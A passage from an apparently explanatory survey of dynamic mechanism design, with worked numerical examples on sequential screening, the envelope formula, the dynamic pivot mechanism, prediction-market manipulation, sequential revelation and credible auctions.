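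To see why, suppose the agent plans to lie several times. She is honest after the last lie, so by assumption she would do at least as well by telling the truth at that point too. The lie before it then becomes the last, and the same argument removes each lie in turn, back to the first. If there is no final period, the argument also needs bounded payoffs and discounting. Then, if a plan of endless lies gained something, she would gain almost as much by stopping after enough periods, but the argument above already rules out a gain from finitely many lies.

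The phrase "at any history" covers histories that can arise only after a lie. Suppose a contractor's cost is either 2 or 6 a year and never changes. A city hires her for two years, pays whatever cost she reports each year, and fines her 10 if the two reports differ. If her cost is 2 and she reports it honestly in both years, she makes no profit. If she lies in only one year, she gains 4 but pays the fine, for a net loss of 6. If she reports 6 in both years, she gains 8 and avoids the fine.

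A designer who checked only for single lies in an otherwise honest record would approve this contract. The principle rules it out, because a contractor who has already falsely reported 6 gets 4 by repeating the lie and loses 10 by telling the truth.

*Dynamic Mechanism Design: A Myersonian Approach* (Pavan, Segal and Toikka, 2014) concentrates on *Markov* signals, where the chances of the next signal depend on the current one and on past outcomes, but not on earlier signals. An agent who has lied then faces the same choice as an honest one with the same record and signal, as in Zhang and Conitzer's model. The paper shows that any rule that can be made truthful here can also be made truthful after lies, so checking single lies is enough. The ten-day agent needs only 2,046 inequalities, one for each combination of earlier reports and current signal.

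The contractor's cost is also Markov, but it doesn't change between years, so no honest contractor has a cost of 2 after reporting 6. The city therefore has to check that case separately. If costs could change, honest contractors would sometimes have a cost of 2 after reporting 6, and the city would see that the fine made them lie.

### Selling a ticket before the traveller knows her plans

*Sequential screening* means asking a buyer what she knows when she signs a contract and asking again after she has learned more. Courty and Li apply it to airline tickets. A traveller first chooses between tickets with different advance payments and refunds, and later decides whether to fly or claim the refund.

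Suppose a seat costs an airline 1 to provide. One third of travellers are leisure travellers, whose value for the seat is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. The other two thirds are business travellers, whose value is equally likely to fall between 0 and 1, if their meeting is cancelled, or between 2 and 3, if it goes ahead. Each traveller knows her group from the start but learns her value only shortly before departure.

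If the airline waits until travellers know their values, it faces values spread evenly between 0 and 3. At a price of p it earns (p − 1)(3 − p)/3 per traveller. The best price is 2, which earns 1/3.

The airline can instead offer two kinds of ticket in advance, one for 1.50 with no refund and one for 1.75 with a refund of 1. A traveller flies only if the seat is worth more to her than the refund. A ticket with advance payment a and refund k is therefore worth E[max(v, k)] − a to her, where v is her eventual value for the seat.

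| Traveller | 1.50, no refund | 1.75, refund of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure | 1.50 − 1.50 = 0 | 1.50 − 1.75 = −0.25 |
| Business | 1.50 − 1.50 = 0 | 1.75 − 1.75 = 0 |

The refund is worth 0.25 to a business traveller, since half the time it replaces a seat worth 0.50 on average with a payment of 1. It is worth nothing to a leisure traveller, who always values the seat at 1 or more. With the first ticket meant for leisure travellers and the second for business travellers, the constraints are:

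- **Leisure, participation:** 1.50 − 1.50 ≥ 0, which binds.
- **Leisure, truth-telling:** 1.50 − 1.50 ≥ 1.50 − 1.75, which holds strictly.
- **Business, participation:** 1.75 − 1.75 ≥ 0, which binds.
- **Business, truth-telling:** 1.75 − 1.75 ≥ 1.50 − 1.50, which binds.

These constraints already cover combined lies, because max(v, k) assumes that the traveller makes her best choice later.

The airline earns 0.50 from each leisure traveller. From each business traveller it collects 1.75 and then pays out 1, either as a refund or as the cost of the seat, which leaves 0.75. Its average profit per traveller is 1/3 × 0.50 + 2/3 × 0.75 = 2/3, twice what it earns by waiting. No mechanism that travellers join voluntarily could earn more, because each traveller flies exactly when the seat is worth more to them than it costs the airline, and the airline keeps the whole surplus.

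This relies on travellers committing before they know their values. A business traveller whose meeting falls through loses 0.75, and a right to withdraw would prevent that loss.

The cheap ticket has to be non-refundable even though leisure travellers would never use a refund. If the ticket cost 1.50 and came with a refund of 1, business travellers would gain 0.25 by buying it. The airline would then have to cut the price of the other ticket to 1.50, and its profit would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

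Courty and Li find that the business ticket should carry a refund equal to the airline's cost of providing the seat, so that business travellers fly exactly when it is efficient. This holds both when business travellers tend to have higher values and when they have the same average value but face more uncertainty. In the first case, the airline gives leisure travellers too large a refund, so some give up seats they value above cost. In the second, it may give them too small a refund, so some fly even though they value the seat below cost. The small refund can be profitable when seats are cheap to provide, because it is especially unattractive to business travellers.

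Their 1998 working paper opens with a different example. Half of potential buyers value a ticket at $600 for certain. The other half, business travellers, value it at $1,000 or nothing, with equal probability. Flying a passenger costs almost nothing. The airline can wait until travellers know their values and charge $600, or it can sell two tickets in advance, a non-refundable one at $600 and a fully refundable one at $1,000. The paper puts the gain from selling early at one third, from $600 to $800 per traveller. But $800 is the average of the two ticket prices and ignores the refunds that half of the business travellers claim. Averaged over all potential buyers, revenue rises from $450 to $550, or 22 per cent.

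*Optimal Pricing of Cloud Services* (2025) extends the approach to customers who choose how much to buy. A cloud provider can ask a customer to commit to a minimum level of spending instead of charging a fee up front. These commitments are the best contracts when raising money early is expensive for customers, which may explain why providers offer them to start-ups.

### The envelope formula

With only two groups, the designer can compare every pair of tickets directly. When signals can take any value in a range, the designer needs the *envelope formula*, which gives the rate at which an honest agent's payoff rises with her signal.

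When a buyer reports only once, a small rise in her value affects her payoff directly, because the item is worth more to her, and indirectly, because she changes her report. The indirect effect is negligible because her original report was already the best one available, and a small change from the best report barely affects her payoff. Her payoff therefore rises with her value at a rate equal to her chance of getting the item.

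When she will receive more signals, a higher signal today also makes later ones higher. Pavan, Segal and Toikka measure this with the *impulse response*, the change in a later signal caused by a small change in today's when all the shocks in between stay the same. Their formula is

V′(s) = E[ Σ δ^t · I_t · ∂u_t/∂s_t ]

V(s) is the expected payoff of an honest agent whose signal today is s, and δ is the discount factor. I_t is the impulse response of her signal t periods from now. The last term is the direct effect of that signal on her payoff in that period, with the outcome held fixed. Payments do not appear in the formula, so the rule for who gets what determines how her expected payoff varies with today's signal.

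Suppose a buyer has an early signal s, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Her eventual value for an item is s + e, where e is a later shock with the same distribution, independent of s. The item costs nothing to supply. Raising s by 1 raises her eventual value by 1, so the impulse response is 1, and V′(s) is the probability that she gets the item.

Selling more often to buyers with a signal of s raises the payoff the seller must leave to buyers with higher signals. The range of higher signals is 100 − s wide, and the seller does best by selling only when the buyer's eventual value is at least 100 − s. The seller can do this with option contracts, in which the buyer pays a fee now for the right to buy later at a *strike price* of 100 − s.

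| Early signal | Strike price | Chance she buys | Average gain from the option | Payoff she keeps | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 40% | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 50 | 50 | 100% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80 | 20 | 100% | 110 | 55 | 55 |

The envelope formula determines the payoffs and therefore the fees. A buyer with a signal of 0 never buys and has a payoff of 0, so her participation constraint binds. The chance of buying rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the signal goes from 0 to 50. It averages 0.2 between signals of 0 and 20, so the expected payoff of a buyer with a signal of 20 must be 0.2 × 20 = 4. Her option is worth 8 on average, so her fee is 8 − 4 = 4.

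The seller earns 58.3 per buyer with these contracts, compared with at most 54.4 from a single price set after buyers learn their values and at most 56.3 from a single price set before.

As before, the buyer earns a surplus only from what she already knows when she signs the contract. The seller would therefore earn no more by observing the shock e directly, even though e accounts for half the variation in her value. Bergemann and Välimäki trace this result to Péter Eső and Balázs Szentes, who separated the early signal from the new information that arrives later.

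The weaker the link between early and late signals, the less the seller restricts sales. If the eventual value were s/2 + e, the impulse response would be 1/2, and the strike price for a buyer with a signal of 20 would fall from 80 to 40. Suppose instead that the buyer uses a service every year, and each year's value is half the previous one plus a new shock. If her first signal is 20, the seller should charge her 80 for each use in the first year, 40 in the second and 20 in the third. By the eleventh year, the price is below 0.1, close to the efficient price of zero.

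Impulse responses also explain why two earlier results differ. David Besanko found in 1985 that when signals follow a process like this one, the best contract restricts the agent's allocation in every period. Marco Battaglini found in 2005 that with only two types, the restrictions end permanently once the agent has the high type. In Besanko's model the first signal always influences later ones, whereas in Battaglini's that influence ends once the agent's type turns high.

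With several bidders, the same calculation gives what Eső and Szentes call a *handicap auction*. In the example, each bidder's score is their eventual value minus 100 − s, and the seller gives the item to the bidder with the highest positive score. A bidder with an early signal of 80 and a value of 100 scores 80, and beats one with an early signal of 30 and a value of 120, who scores 50. The seller sometimes gives the item to a bidder who values it less because bidders then lose more by understating their early signals.

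### Why the formula is not enough

The envelope formula is necessary for truth-telling but not sufficient. Suppose a seller wants to give an item only to buyers who value it below 50. The formula then requires buyers' payoffs to rise one for one with value up to 50 and stay level above that. The seller can meet this requirement by giving the item free to buyers who report a value below 50 and paying everyone else 50. But a buyer who values the item at 90 would get 50 by reporting honestly and 90 by reporting a value below 50.

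The designer therefore needs a further condition. Let D(z, r) be the rate at which an agent's expected payoff rises with her true signal z if she reports r today and is honest later. The gain from honestly reporting s instead of r is then

∫ [D(z, z) − D(z, r)] dz, from z = r to z = s

Pavan, Segal and Toikka call the requirement that this is never negative *integral monotonicity*. They prove that, with Markov signals and regularity conditions, a rule can be made truthful if and only if it satisfies this requirement. In the example, let s = 90 and r = 30. Between those values, the honest payoff rises by 20 and the payoff from always reporting 30 rises by 60, so the integral is −40, and the buyer gains 40 by lying.

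For a single item and a single report, the condition requires only that higher types be at least as likely to get the item. With several periods, one report can affect many outcomes, and no equally simple test is both necessary and sufficient. A designer can use a stricter test, which requires every outcome to rise with every current and past report. The option contracts above pass this test because a buyer with a higher early signal has a lower strike price.

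Some good rules fail the stricter test. One is the best auction that Pavan, Segal and Toikka find for *experience goods*, which bidders learn to value by using them. A bidder who reports a higher value may get to try the good sooner, find out sooner that she dislikes it, and then receive it less often. The auction still passes a weaker test, which requires outcomes to rise with reports only on average over time and over future signals.

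The designer usually ignores all constraints except those against small lies and the participation constraint of the lowest type, finds the most profitable rule, and then checks monotonicity. Pavan, Segal and Toikka concede that the last step succeeds only under "fairly stringent conditions". A common version of this method keeps only the constraints that stop each type from imitating the one just below it. Li and Shi (2025), in *Stochastic Sequential Screening*, report that this version often fails when there are a few initial types. They instead keep the constraints between neighbouring types in both directions, and use the result to study when a seller gains from lotteries. In their work on withdrawal rights, Krähmer and Strausz also had to include constraints against large lies.

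### Paying agents for their effect on others

A designer who wants efficiency rather than maximum revenue already knows which rule to use and only needs payments that make honesty optimal. In the *dynamic pivot mechanism*, Bergemann and Välimäki give each agent her *marginal contribution*, which is the total value everyone can expect if she takes part minus what the others could expect without her. Her report doesn't affect the second amount, so her payoff rises exactly when the total value does.

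The mechanism pays her this amount in instalments. Let M_t be her marginal contribution from period t onward. Her payoff in period t should be

m_t = M_t − δ · E[M_{t+1}]

She therefore pays the value of what she receives in that period minus m_t.

Bergemann and Välimäki illustrate this with two bidders for an item that the designer can award only once, either now or next period. Suppose Ann values it at 50 in either period. Bea will learn next period whether she values it at 100 or at nothing. For now, only she knows that the chance of 100 is 60 per cent. Everyone discounts next period's payoffs by 10 per cent.

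Giving the item to Bea now is worth 60 on average, and giving it to Ann is worth 50. Waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50) = 72, so the designer should wait. Without Ann, the best choice would be to give the item to Bea at once, which is worth 60, so Ann's marginal contribution is 72 − 60 = 12. Without Bea, the best choice would be to give it to Ann at once, which is worth 50, so Bea's marginal contribution is 72 − 50 = 22.

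| | Pays now | Expected gain next period, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 50 = 18 | 12 |
| Bea | 5 | 0.9 × 0.6 × 50 = 27 | 22 |

Both bidders pay now even though neither gets the item yet. Ann pays 6 because her presence delays an award worth 60 to Bea, and the delay reduces that value by a tenth. Bea likewise pays 5 for delaying an award worth 50 to Ann. Next period the designer holds an ordinary second-price auction, in which Bea pays 50 if she wins and Ann pays nothing.

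If Bea exaggerates her chance enough to get the item at once, she pays 50 for something worth 60 and gains 10 instead of 22. If she understates it so much that Ann gets the item at once, she gains nothing. Any report between these extremes leads to the same decision and payment as a truthful report.

The mechanism satisfies the ex post truth-telling constraints in each period, given the signals that have arrived so far. Honesty is not a dominant strategy, and an agent may later wish she had reported differently, because new signals keep arriving. The designer must know how signals change over time to identify the efficient decision. Marginal contributions are never negative here, so both bidders are willing to join. An agent keeps whatever she adds to the total, so she has the right incentive to invest in raising her own value.

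### Balancing the payments

In the auction, the seller can keep the 11 that Ann and Bea pay, but partners in a joint project may have nobody outside the group to collect a surplus or cover a deficit. For such groups, Susan Athey and Ilya Segal (2013) designed a mechanism in which the payments always sum to zero. It adapts the method that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet used for public goods.

Suppose Ann can do a job for Bea at a cost of 1 or 5, and Bea would gain 3 or 7, all equally likely. The job is worth doing unless the cost is 5 and the gain is 3. Ann reports her cost first, Bea hears it, and Bea then reports her gain. Without payments, Ann would always claim a cost of 5 and Bea a gain of 7.

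The older method pays each of them the average effect of her report on the other, minus the effect expected before she reported, and charges the other for that payment. If Bea reports 7, Ann always does the job, at an average cost of 3. If Bea reports 3, Ann does it only when her cost is 1, so her average cost is 0.50. Ann's expected cost before Bea reports is 1.75, so Bea pays 1.25 for reporting 7 and receives 1.25 for reporting 3.

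This works if Bea doesn't know Ann's report. But suppose she knows that Ann reported 5, and her own gain is 3. Bea gets 1.25 if she is honest and 3 − 1.25 = 1.75 if she claims a gain of 7, so she lies.

Athey and Segal's mechanism recalculates the effect using all earlier reports. After Ann reports 5, Bea's report costs Ann 5 if it is 7 and nothing if it is 3, so the average cost is 2.50. Bea now pays 2.50 for reporting 7 and receives 2.50 for reporting 3. If her gain is 3, she gets 2.50 by being honest and 0.50 by lying. If Ann has reported 1, the job goes ahead in any case, so Bea neither pays nor receives anything for her report.

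Ann receives 0.75 for reporting a cost of 1 and pays 0.75 for reporting a cost of 5, which keeps her honest in the same way. She also funds Bea's payments, but if Bea is honest, these average zero whichever cost Ann reports, so they don't affect Ann's report. When agents report over many periods, the designer repeats this calculation after each new signal.

Bergemann and Välimäki note that the balanced mechanism does not generally satisfy participation constraints. In the example, Ann expects to lose 3.25 if her cost is 5, so Bea would have to pay her a fixed amount of at least 3.25 to make her willing to join. But if Bea's gain is 3, she expects only 2.75 from the mechanism. No fixed payment therefore makes both partners willing to join, whatever their types, once they know their own signals. If they sign before learning anything, Ann expects to lose 1.75 and Bea expects to gain 4.25, so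 any fixed payment to Ann between these amounts makes both willing to join.

### Forecasters who speak twice

Forecasting markets are a simple setting for testing what happens when an agent can report more than once. Under a *market scoring rule*, traders take turns changing one public forecast. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives, for each of her forecasts, its score minus the score of the forecast it replaced.

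Suppose the market pays $100 times the reduction in squared error, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A trader who believes the probability is p expects to earn 100 × [(q − p)² − (r − p)²] dollars by changing the forecast from q to r. She has no control over q, so if she reports only once, she does best by setting r equal to p.

Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) point out in *Gaming Prediction Markets* that honesty is optimal only if traders ignore how their forecasts affect their profits from later trades. A trader who will report again may do better by withholding information or misleading the others. Whether she does better this way depends on how the traders' signals are related.

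Suppose first that a machine works only if both of its components work, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of working. Ann has tested one component and Bea the other. The forecast that the machine works starts at 25 per cent. Ann reports first, then Bea, then Ann again.

If Ann is honest, she moves the forecast to 50 per cent after a pass or to zero after a failure. Either change earns her $6.25 on average. Bea then knows both results and announces the answer, so Ann has nothing to add.

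If Ann says nothing at first, Bea moves the forecast to 50 per cent when her test shows that her component works, and to zero when it shows that it doesn't. In the first case, Ann can then give the final answer and earn $25. Bea's component works half the time, so waiting earns Ann $12.50 on average.

If Ann's component has failed, she can do better still by pretending that it passed. This costs her $18.75 at first. But half the time Bea then announces that the machine works, and Ann earns $100 by correcting her, so she gains $31.25 on average from the lie.

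Suppose instead that Ann and Bea have separate opinions about whether a product is good, each right 80 per cent of the time, and that the forecast starts at 50 per cent.

| Ann's first move | Two components | Two opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast | $6.25 | $9.00 |
| No change | $12.50 | $4.24 |
| Forecast for the opposite signal | $31.25 after a failure, $6.25 after a pass | −$7.54 |

The figures are calculated assuming that Bea treats silence as uninformative and any forecast as honest. Ann's result becomes more valuable once she knows Bea's when there are two components, but with two opinions, Bea's forecast already conveys much of what Ann could have added. In that case, Ann should speak first and honestly.

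The market can discourage waiting by reducing the payments for later changes. In the component example, halving the payments for the last turn is just enough to remove Ann's gain from either waiting or lying. But lower payments also give traders who have to pay for their information less reason to collect it late.

Honest traders can also fail to pool what they know. Suppose the question is whether two fair coins match, and each trader has seen one coin. Neither learns anything about the answer from her own coin, so both leave the forecast at 50 per cent, although together they know the answer. According to *Gaming Dynamic Parimutuel Markets*, Michael Ostrovsky found that traders eventually reveal everything they know in equilibrium if the question meets a condition called *separability*, which the coin question does not.

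When a question will never get a checkable answer, a market could pay earlier forecasters by how close they came to a later forecast. Suppose Ann speaks once in the two-opinion example and the market scores her against Bea's forecast. Honesty again earns her $9 on average, because Bea's forecast is right on average. If Ann instead forecasts as though she had seen the opposite signal, she loses only $0.53 on average, compared with $27 if the market scored her against the truth, because her lie also pulls Bea's forecast toward her own. If Bea had no information of her own, she would repeat Ann's forecast, and Ann would earn $9 whether she lied or not. Such a market therefore needs later forecasters who bring new information, and some other way to pay the last one.

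## How a mechanism that meets its constraints can still fail

A feasible mechanism has an equilibrium in which everyone joins and tells the truth, but the agents may behave differently. Each truth-telling constraint assumes that everyone else is honest, so agents who expect lies may have good reason to lie too. The constraints also allow cases where an agent does equally well by lying. They assume that the operator is honest, and they depend on beliefs that the designer may have got wrong.

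### Giving up in a second-price auction

Suppose Ann and Bea bid in turn, in public, in a second-price auction for an item that each values at between 0 and 6. Ann bids first. Bea then bids her value, unless Ann has bid more than that, in which case Bea bids zero. She loses nothing by bidding zero, because she could win only by paying more than the item is worth to her.

Ann can exploit this by bidding 7 whatever her value and taking the item for free. If she values it at 2 and Bea values it at 6, the wrong bidder wins and the seller earns nothing instead of 2. Both bidders are playing best replies, although honest bidding is also an equilibrium of this auction.

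*Sequential Preference Revelation in Incomplete Information Settings* (Schummer and Velez, 2021) traces the problem to *bossiness*. A rule is bossy if an agent can change someone else's payoff, but not her own, by changing her report. For example, Bea loses whether she bids 5 or 0, but her bid sets the price Ann pays.

She could also use a losing bid to hurt Ann. In an example from *Optimal Strategies in Sequential Bidding*, later bidders who cannot win bid one less than the highest bid so far. A bidder who values the item at 2 then pays 1 if she bids 2, but nothing if she bids 1. So an early bidder should bid above her value if she expects her rivals to give up, and below it if she expects them to push up the price. The paper proves that only the last bidder has a dominant strategy.

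A designer can look for this weakness by listing the reports that give an agent the same payoff as the truth and checking whether any of them affects another agent. Sealed bids help because Bea then risks losing a bargain if she bids zero. The bad equilibrium still exists, though, because zero is a best reply if Bea is certain that Ann will bid 7.

### When an honest report misleads the next agent

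Some rules, including median voting and the *uniform rule* for sharing a divisible good, are not bossy. Under the uniform rule, if total requests exceed the supply, everyone faces the same cap, and those who ask for less get what they asked for. If total requests fall short of the supply, a common floor works the same way. When everyone reports at once, nobody can gain by lying.

Schummer and Velez show that a mechanism can still fail when agents report publicly and in turn. In their first example, Ann, Bea, Cleo and Dora share four units and report in that order. Each wants her share to be as close as possible to her ideal amount, or *peak*. Bea's peak is 1 or 2 with equal probability, whatever the others want. The peaks of Ann, Cleo and Dora are (2, 2, 2), (2.5, 0, 0) or (3, 0, 0), each with equal probability.

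In the equilibrium they describe, everyone reports their peak truthfully, with two exceptions. Ann reports 2.5 when her peak is 3, and Bea reports 2 if she hears Ann report 3. When the true peaks are 3, 1, 0 and 0, the possibilities are as follows.

| | Reports | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| Equilibrium | 2.5, 1, 0, 0 | 2.5, 1, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Ann switches to the truth | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 |

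Ann lies because Bea would misread the truth. If Ann reported her true peak of 3, Bea would conclude that it was really 2, which would mean that Cleo and Dora also wanted 2 each. The good would then be so scarce that Bea would get one unit whether she asked for 1 or 2, so she would see no harm in asking for 2. But Cleo and Dora want nothing, so Bea would end up with a unit she doesn't want, at Ann's expense.

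If Bea's peak is 2, Ann gets 2 units whether she is honest or lies. Before she knows Bea's peak, Ann therefore expects 2 units if she is honest and 2.25 if she lies, so she strictly prefers to lie.

Bayes' rule does not rule out Bea's perverse-looking belief, because Ann never says 3 in this equilibrium. Sequential equilibrium requires only that small mistakes could explain the belief. Suppose Ann says 3 by mistake one time in 100 when her peak is 2, and one time in 10,000 otherwise. Bea should then be 98 per cent sure that Ann's peak is 2, and she approaches certainty as the mistakes become rarer in the same pattern. Schummer and Velez report that the equilibrium also passes standard tests of whether such beliefs are plausible.

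They exclude the problem with a condition called *Cartesian support*, which requires that what some agents know about their own types never rules out a type that another agent could otherwise have. A designer can test this by listing every possible combination of types and swapping one agent's type between combinations. The condition fails here because giving Cleo a peak of 2 when Ann's is 3 produces a combination that cannot occur. It also fails if Bea knows that two of the others are siblings with identical tastes, or competitors with opposite ones.

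If the reporting order is fixed, the condition holds, and the rule is neither bossy nor open to manipulation when everyone reports at once, every sequential equilibrium gives the agents the payoffs they would get from honesty. Honesty is also a best reply in each of these equilibria. With only two agents, the result holds without the condition.

Independent types always satisfy the condition, and so does any prior that gives every combination of types some probability, however small. If the probability is small, the incentive to report truthfully may be small too. If Bea thought there was a 1 per cent chance that Cleo and Dora wanted nothing, she would lose only 0.01 on average by asking for an extra unit.

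When the condition fails, the designer can hide Ann's report from Bea. Letting Bea report last would also work in this example, because she would already have heard Cleo and Dora ask for nothing.

A random reporting order creates a similar problem even with independent types. In Schummer and Velez's second example, there are eight units, and the agents see earlier reports but not who made them. Three of the agents nearly always have a peak of 2.5, and occasionally 2.9 or 3. The fourth nearly always wants nothing, and occasionally 2 or 3. If the first report is 3, the high-demand agents who report next assume the fourth agent made it and conclude that everyone still to report wants a lot. They therefore see no harm in exaggerating and also report 3.

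A high-demand agent who reports first and has a peak of 3 does better by reporting 2.9. When the others have their usual peaks, reporting 2.9 gets her 2.9 units. If she truthfully reports 3, she gets 2.67, 2.75 or 3 units with equal probability, depending on when the fourth agent reports, which averages about 2.81. To rule this out, Schummer and Velez require that all agents' types come from the same set, and that an agent's payoff does not depend on which of the others made which report.

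Some public authorities already reveal reports as they arrive. Schummer and Velez mention the Wake County school district in North Carolina, where parents can see summaries of the preferences submitted so far, and Estonian municipalities that list families' kindergarten preferences online.

### Lies that cost nothing under Groves payments

Under Groves payments, an agent who has heard earlier reports can sometimes lie at no cost to herself, as Bea did when she cut Ann's tax. Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2008), in *Sequential pivotal mechanisms for public project problems*, consider a project that costs 300, shared equally among three people who value it at 110, 80 and 110. The total just covers the cost, so the project goes ahead. The first and third people are pivotal, and each pays a tax of 10. If they report in that order, the third person can choose among these reports:

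| Third person's report | Project | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 (the truth) | Goes ahead | 0, −20, 0 | −20 |
| 300 | Goes ahead | 10, −20, 0 | −10 |
| 0 | Cancelled | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

She gets 0 in every case. No truthful mechanism that runs without a subsidy can improve on these taxes in some cases without doing worse in others, so a considerate lie helps the group in a way that redesigning the taxes could not. But a designer who added up the reports to find the project's value would get 490 or 190 instead of 300.

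The same freedom lets a spiteful person do harm. In an earlier example from Apt and Estévez-Fernández, the values are 60, 70 and 150, so the project fails, and the first two people pay taxes of 20 and 10. If the third person reports last, she can cancel both taxes by reporting 0 or raise them to 39 and 29 by reporting 169. Either way, the project fails and she pays nothing.

The designer can prevent both kinds of lie by keeping the reports secret until everyone has spoken. The third person then can't tell which false reports would leave the decision unchanged, and a wrong guess could cost her money.

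### Buying a margin

When an agent does equally well by lying and by telling the truth, a small cost or a side interest can lead it to lie. For example, buyers 3 and 4 in the adviser's queue had nothing at stake in their reports. A designer who expects such pressures can require that honesty leave each agent better off than lying by some margin.

The seller's original menu offers the item at 4 and a half chance of it at 1. If the seller wants each binding constraint to hold with a margin of m, the seller must cut the price of the half chance to 1 − m so that the low type gains m from joining. This also makes the half chance more attractive to the high type, so the seller must cut the price of the item to 4 − 2m, with one m to offset the cheaper half chance and the other to create the margin.

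Average revenue falls from 2.50 to 2.50 − 1.5m, so each cent of margin costs the seller 1.5 cents per buyer. The cost grows with the number of types because each type's discount must exceed that of the type below. With ten equally likely types, each tempted to imitate the next one down, a cent of margin costs 5.5 cents per buyer.

When agents have nothing at stake, the designer has to pay for the whole incentive. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) gives the example of Alice, who hires a plumber and then reports whether the work was good. Good plumbers satisfy 90 per cent of customers and bad ones 15 per cent, and Alice is initially 80 per cent sure that hers is good. After seeing his work, she thinks another customer will be satisfied with probability 0.87 if it was good and 0.39 if it was bad.

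Suppose a website pays a customer reviewing a plumber only if her report matches another customer's. It pays $1.54 for a matching good report and $2.62 for a matching bad one. If the work was good, she expects $1.34 from reporting honestly and $0.34 from lying. If it was bad, she expects $1.60 and $0.60. Honesty earns her $1 more in expectation either way, and the website pays about $1.40 per report on average. If the plumber might offer her $5 to lie, the website would have to pay more than five times as much to keep her honest.

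*Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2012) uses a linear program to find the cheapest payments of this kind. The honesty constraints include a margin for what the reporter could gain elsewhere by lying, and the participation constraint accounts for the cost of reporting.

A designer can make honesty strictly best at almost no cost if the size of the incentive doesn't matter. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) points out that multiplying all payments by a small positive number keeps honesty strictly best and makes the designer's largest possible loss as small as desired. If the website divided its payments by 100, it would pay only 1.4 cents per report, but Alice would lie for a bribe of 2 cents.

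A margin does not remove other equilibria either. If all customers always report bad work, every report matches and each customer collects $2.62, far more than honesty pays. To fix this, Jurca and Faltings compare each report with at least four others and pay more when all but one match it than when all of them do. Honest reports tend to produce this near-agreement because even the best plumber sometimes does a bad job.

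### An operator who misreports the bids

So far the agents have had to trust whoever runs the mechanism. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, study an auctioneer who talks to each bidder privately and will break the rules if no single bidder can tell. Suppose a bidder offers $100 in a second-price auction and the next highest bid is $60. The auctioneer can charge her $99, because for all she knows somebody else bid $99. Akbarpour and Li call a deviation *safe* if what each bidder sees could have happened under the rules. An auction is *credible* if the auctioneer cannot gain from any safe deviation.

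In practice, auctioneers can be tempted to raise the price after seeing the bids. Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut whose wife was upset that he had charged a trusting elderly customer the full amount of his mail bid on every lot. They also quote an industry newsletter's report that some online advertising auctions raised their price floors after the bids came in.

Their main result is that an auction that maximises revenue can have any two of three properties, but not all three. The properties are that the auction is *static* (each bidder bids once without learning anything about the others), that honesty is a dominant strategy, and that the auction is credible. The result covers auctions in which only the winner pays and the bidders' values are independent and follow the same distribution, subject to a regularity condition.

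| Auction | Static | Honesty is dominant | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner knows she should pay exactly her bid, so the auctioneer cannot charge her more. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer could invent rival bids but would risk driving away the real bidder. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and the last rival drops out at 60. Selling at once earns 60. A fake bid that raised the price to 70 would keep the remaining bidder only 75 per cent of the time, so it would earn 52.50 on average.

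This deterrent works only if the reserve price maximises revenue, as 50 does here. If the auctioneer had promised a reserve of 20 and the last rival dropped out at 20, the auctioneer could raise expected revenue from 20 to 31.25 by placing fake bids up to 50.

Akbarpour and Li's proof also provides a simple test of whether an auction is credible. It is not credible if, at any point, a bidder might win without hearing from the auctioneer again and could still pay more than one price, because the auctioneer can always charge her the higher one.

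Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, find that even a first-price auction can fail this standard if the seller's own cost is private. In their example, each of two bidders values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. A seller with no costs should set a reserve of 1, and a high-value bidder then bids 5/3. A seller with a cost of 0.7 should set a reserve of 2. Once the first bidder has offered 5/3, a seller with no costs can pretend to have the higher cost and tell the second bidder the reserve is 2. The second bidder pays 2 half the time, and otherwise the seller can still accept the first offer, so expected revenue rises from 1.67 to 1.83. If bidders foresee this, they bid less, and the seller is worse off.

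The ascending auction is still credible in this setting, and announcing the reserve publicly makes the first-price auction credible again. Akbarpour and Li prove that letting groups of bidders share what they saw afterwards never gives the auctioneer more ways to cheat undetected, and may remove some. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes later designs that use a public broadcast channel and achieve all three properties under stronger assumptions about values.

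A designer who hides earlier reports to relax the truth-telling constraints also makes the agents easier to cheat, because they see less. One compromise is to keep reports secret until the last agent has reported and then let the agents compare them.

### Beliefs that are slightly wrong

Constraints that hold with slack still hold when the designer is slightly wrong about what agents believe. With the website's payments, Alice prefers to report good work whenever she thinks the probability that another customer will be satisfied is above 2.62/(2.62 + 1.54), or 0.63. Her actual belief is 0.87 after good work and 0.39 after bad work, so neither is close to the threshold. The website designed the payments for someone who starts out 80 per cent sure that the plumber is good, but honest reporting is still the best choice for anyone who starts out between about 23 and 94 per cent sure.

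A binding constraint has no slack to protect it. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1988 that a seller can use correlation between bidders' values to extract their whole surplus. Suppose Ann values an item at 6 or 2 with equal probability, and Bea's value matches hers 75 per cent of the time. The seller charges Ann the value she reports and makes her bet that Bea's report will match hers. Ann wins 2 if the reports match and loses 6 if they don't.

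If Ann reports her value honestly, she breaks even on the bet. If her value is 6 and she reports 2, she saves 4 on the price but loses an average of 4 on the bet. She is therefore willing to join and tell the truth, and the seller collects her full value, which averages 4.

Suppose the values match only 70 per cent of the time, and Ann knows this but the seller does not. If Ann reports honestly, she now loses 0.40 on the bet. If her value is 2, she stays out. If it is 6, she reports 2 and gains 0.40. The seller collects 5.60 when her value is 6 and nothing when it is 2, or 2.80 on average. An error of five percentage points therefore violates both the participation and truth-telling constraints and reduces the seller's expected revenue by 30 per cent.

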